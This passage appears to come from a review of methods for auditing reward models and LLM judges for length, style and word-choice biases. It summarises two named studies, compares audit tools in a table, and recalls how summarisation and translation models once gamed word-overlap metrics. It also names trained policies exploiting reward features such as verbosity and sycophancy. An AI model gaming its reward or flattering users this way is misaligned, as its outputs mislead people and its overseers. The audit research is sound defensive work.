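Several recent tools cover parts of this procedure. The most formal is *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which tested 26 reward models and LLM judges with ten kinds of changes. Five alter the prompt, for example by adding typing errors, and five alter the responses, for example by adding length or Markdown or substituting synonyms.

For each preference pair, they use the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the scorer's confidence in the correct choice before and after the change. They divide the average fall in confidence by its standard deviation to get an effect size. To see whether chance could explain the fall, they randomly reverse the sign of each pair's difference many times and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the one observed. They use a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control false alarms.

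On chat prompts, extra length significantly reduced the confidence of 4 of the 26 scorers, while replacing words with synonyms did so for 20. This suggests that many scorers are sensitive to particular words. But automatic synonyms can be awkward or slightly wrong, so lower confidence may sometimes be reasonable.

The test is not well suited to finding a simple length bias, because a fixed bonus per word cancels out of the reward difference when both responses in a pair get longer by the same amount. The test also detects only falls in confidence, so one Skywork model passed even though it became more confident when the responses were longer (effect size −0.382).

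Zang and colleagues also trained policies with ten of the reward models. The reward models that had done worse in the audit produced policies that declined more in quality when training included the same kinds of changes, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This is encouraging, but the researchers deliberately chose five low-risk and five high-risk models, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would. They measured overall quality and did not track which features the policies learned to exploit.

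*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) combines tests on fixed pairs with optimization. One of its test sets consists of Chatbot Arena votes that conflict with style. The five original reward models agreed with 20% to 51% of these votes, and four were well below the 50% expected from random choices. A correction can therefore raise accuracy on this set by making the scorer more random, so the developer also needs pairs in which style and preference agree. For the optimization tests, the researchers used best-of-N and a training run with two different policies. After their correction, an independent LLM judge found less unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy, and about the same quality.

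The table compares these tools with some of the earlier ones:

| Tool or study | Standard for a correct verdict | Parts of the audit covered |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Correctness | Conflicts between style and correctness |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Majority of three people | Human reference, correlations, rewritten pairs |
| Soumik | A tie when the content is the same | Rewritten pairs, a small comparison with readers |
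| Zang and colleagues | Existing preference labels | Rewritten pairs, overall quality after training |
| Liu and colleagues (BiasReducer) | Existing labels and public votes | Conflicts with style, best-of-N, training |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Accuracy and win rates | Correlations within prompts, best-of-N, training |

None of these studies tests what human readers learned from the selected answers, and none isolates sentence length or grade level. A developer could combine the rewritten pairs and human judgments of Bharadwaj and colleagues with the training tests of Lamparth and colleagues, but would still have to design the reader test and write pairs that isolate sentence length or grade level.

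### Mistakes known from text-evaluation metrics

Researchers who evaluate machine translation and summaries faced many of these problems before reward models became common. Their early metrics counted the words that a text shared with a human reference. When other researchers used these metrics as rewards, models learned to write text that contained the right words but was not fluent. Gehrmann argues that reward-model researchers are repeating such mistakes because they rarely read this older work. In an analysis of papers from 2021 to 2025, less than 10% of citations were from one field to the other.

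Two small experiments partly support the argument. The first tested how well CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022, identifies the better of two translations. On the harder pairs, it averaged 77% for translations into German and Chinese, compared with 70.5% for GPT-4o. For translations into English, it reached only 59%, while GPT-4o averaged 74%. The older metric is a useful baseline but not a general replacement.

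The second experiment tested whether the original article supported a summary's claims. A metric trained for this task had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, compared with 0.50 for the best LLM judge. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while human raters agreed on only 73%. Two judges may agree because they rely on the same surface features, so a developer should not use a second LLM judge as the only reference in an audit.

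Metrics researchers distinguish between ranking whole systems and ranking single outputs, and a metric can be good at one and poor at the other. Gehrmann adds that benchmarks for reward models mostly ignore whether the size of a score difference is meaningful, which matters when training uses those differences. Gehrmann also credits Frick and colleagues with finding that a pessimistic summary of a reward model's results predicts the trained policy's performance better than the average does. An audit should therefore report results for the worst subject or feature separately.

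Gehrmann opposes merging the two fields because of Goodhart's law. For an audit, this means keeping some prompts and readers out of development. If the hypothetical company keeps adjusting its reward model until the model passes the same 400 rewritten pairs, those pairs will no longer show whether the company has fixed the problem.
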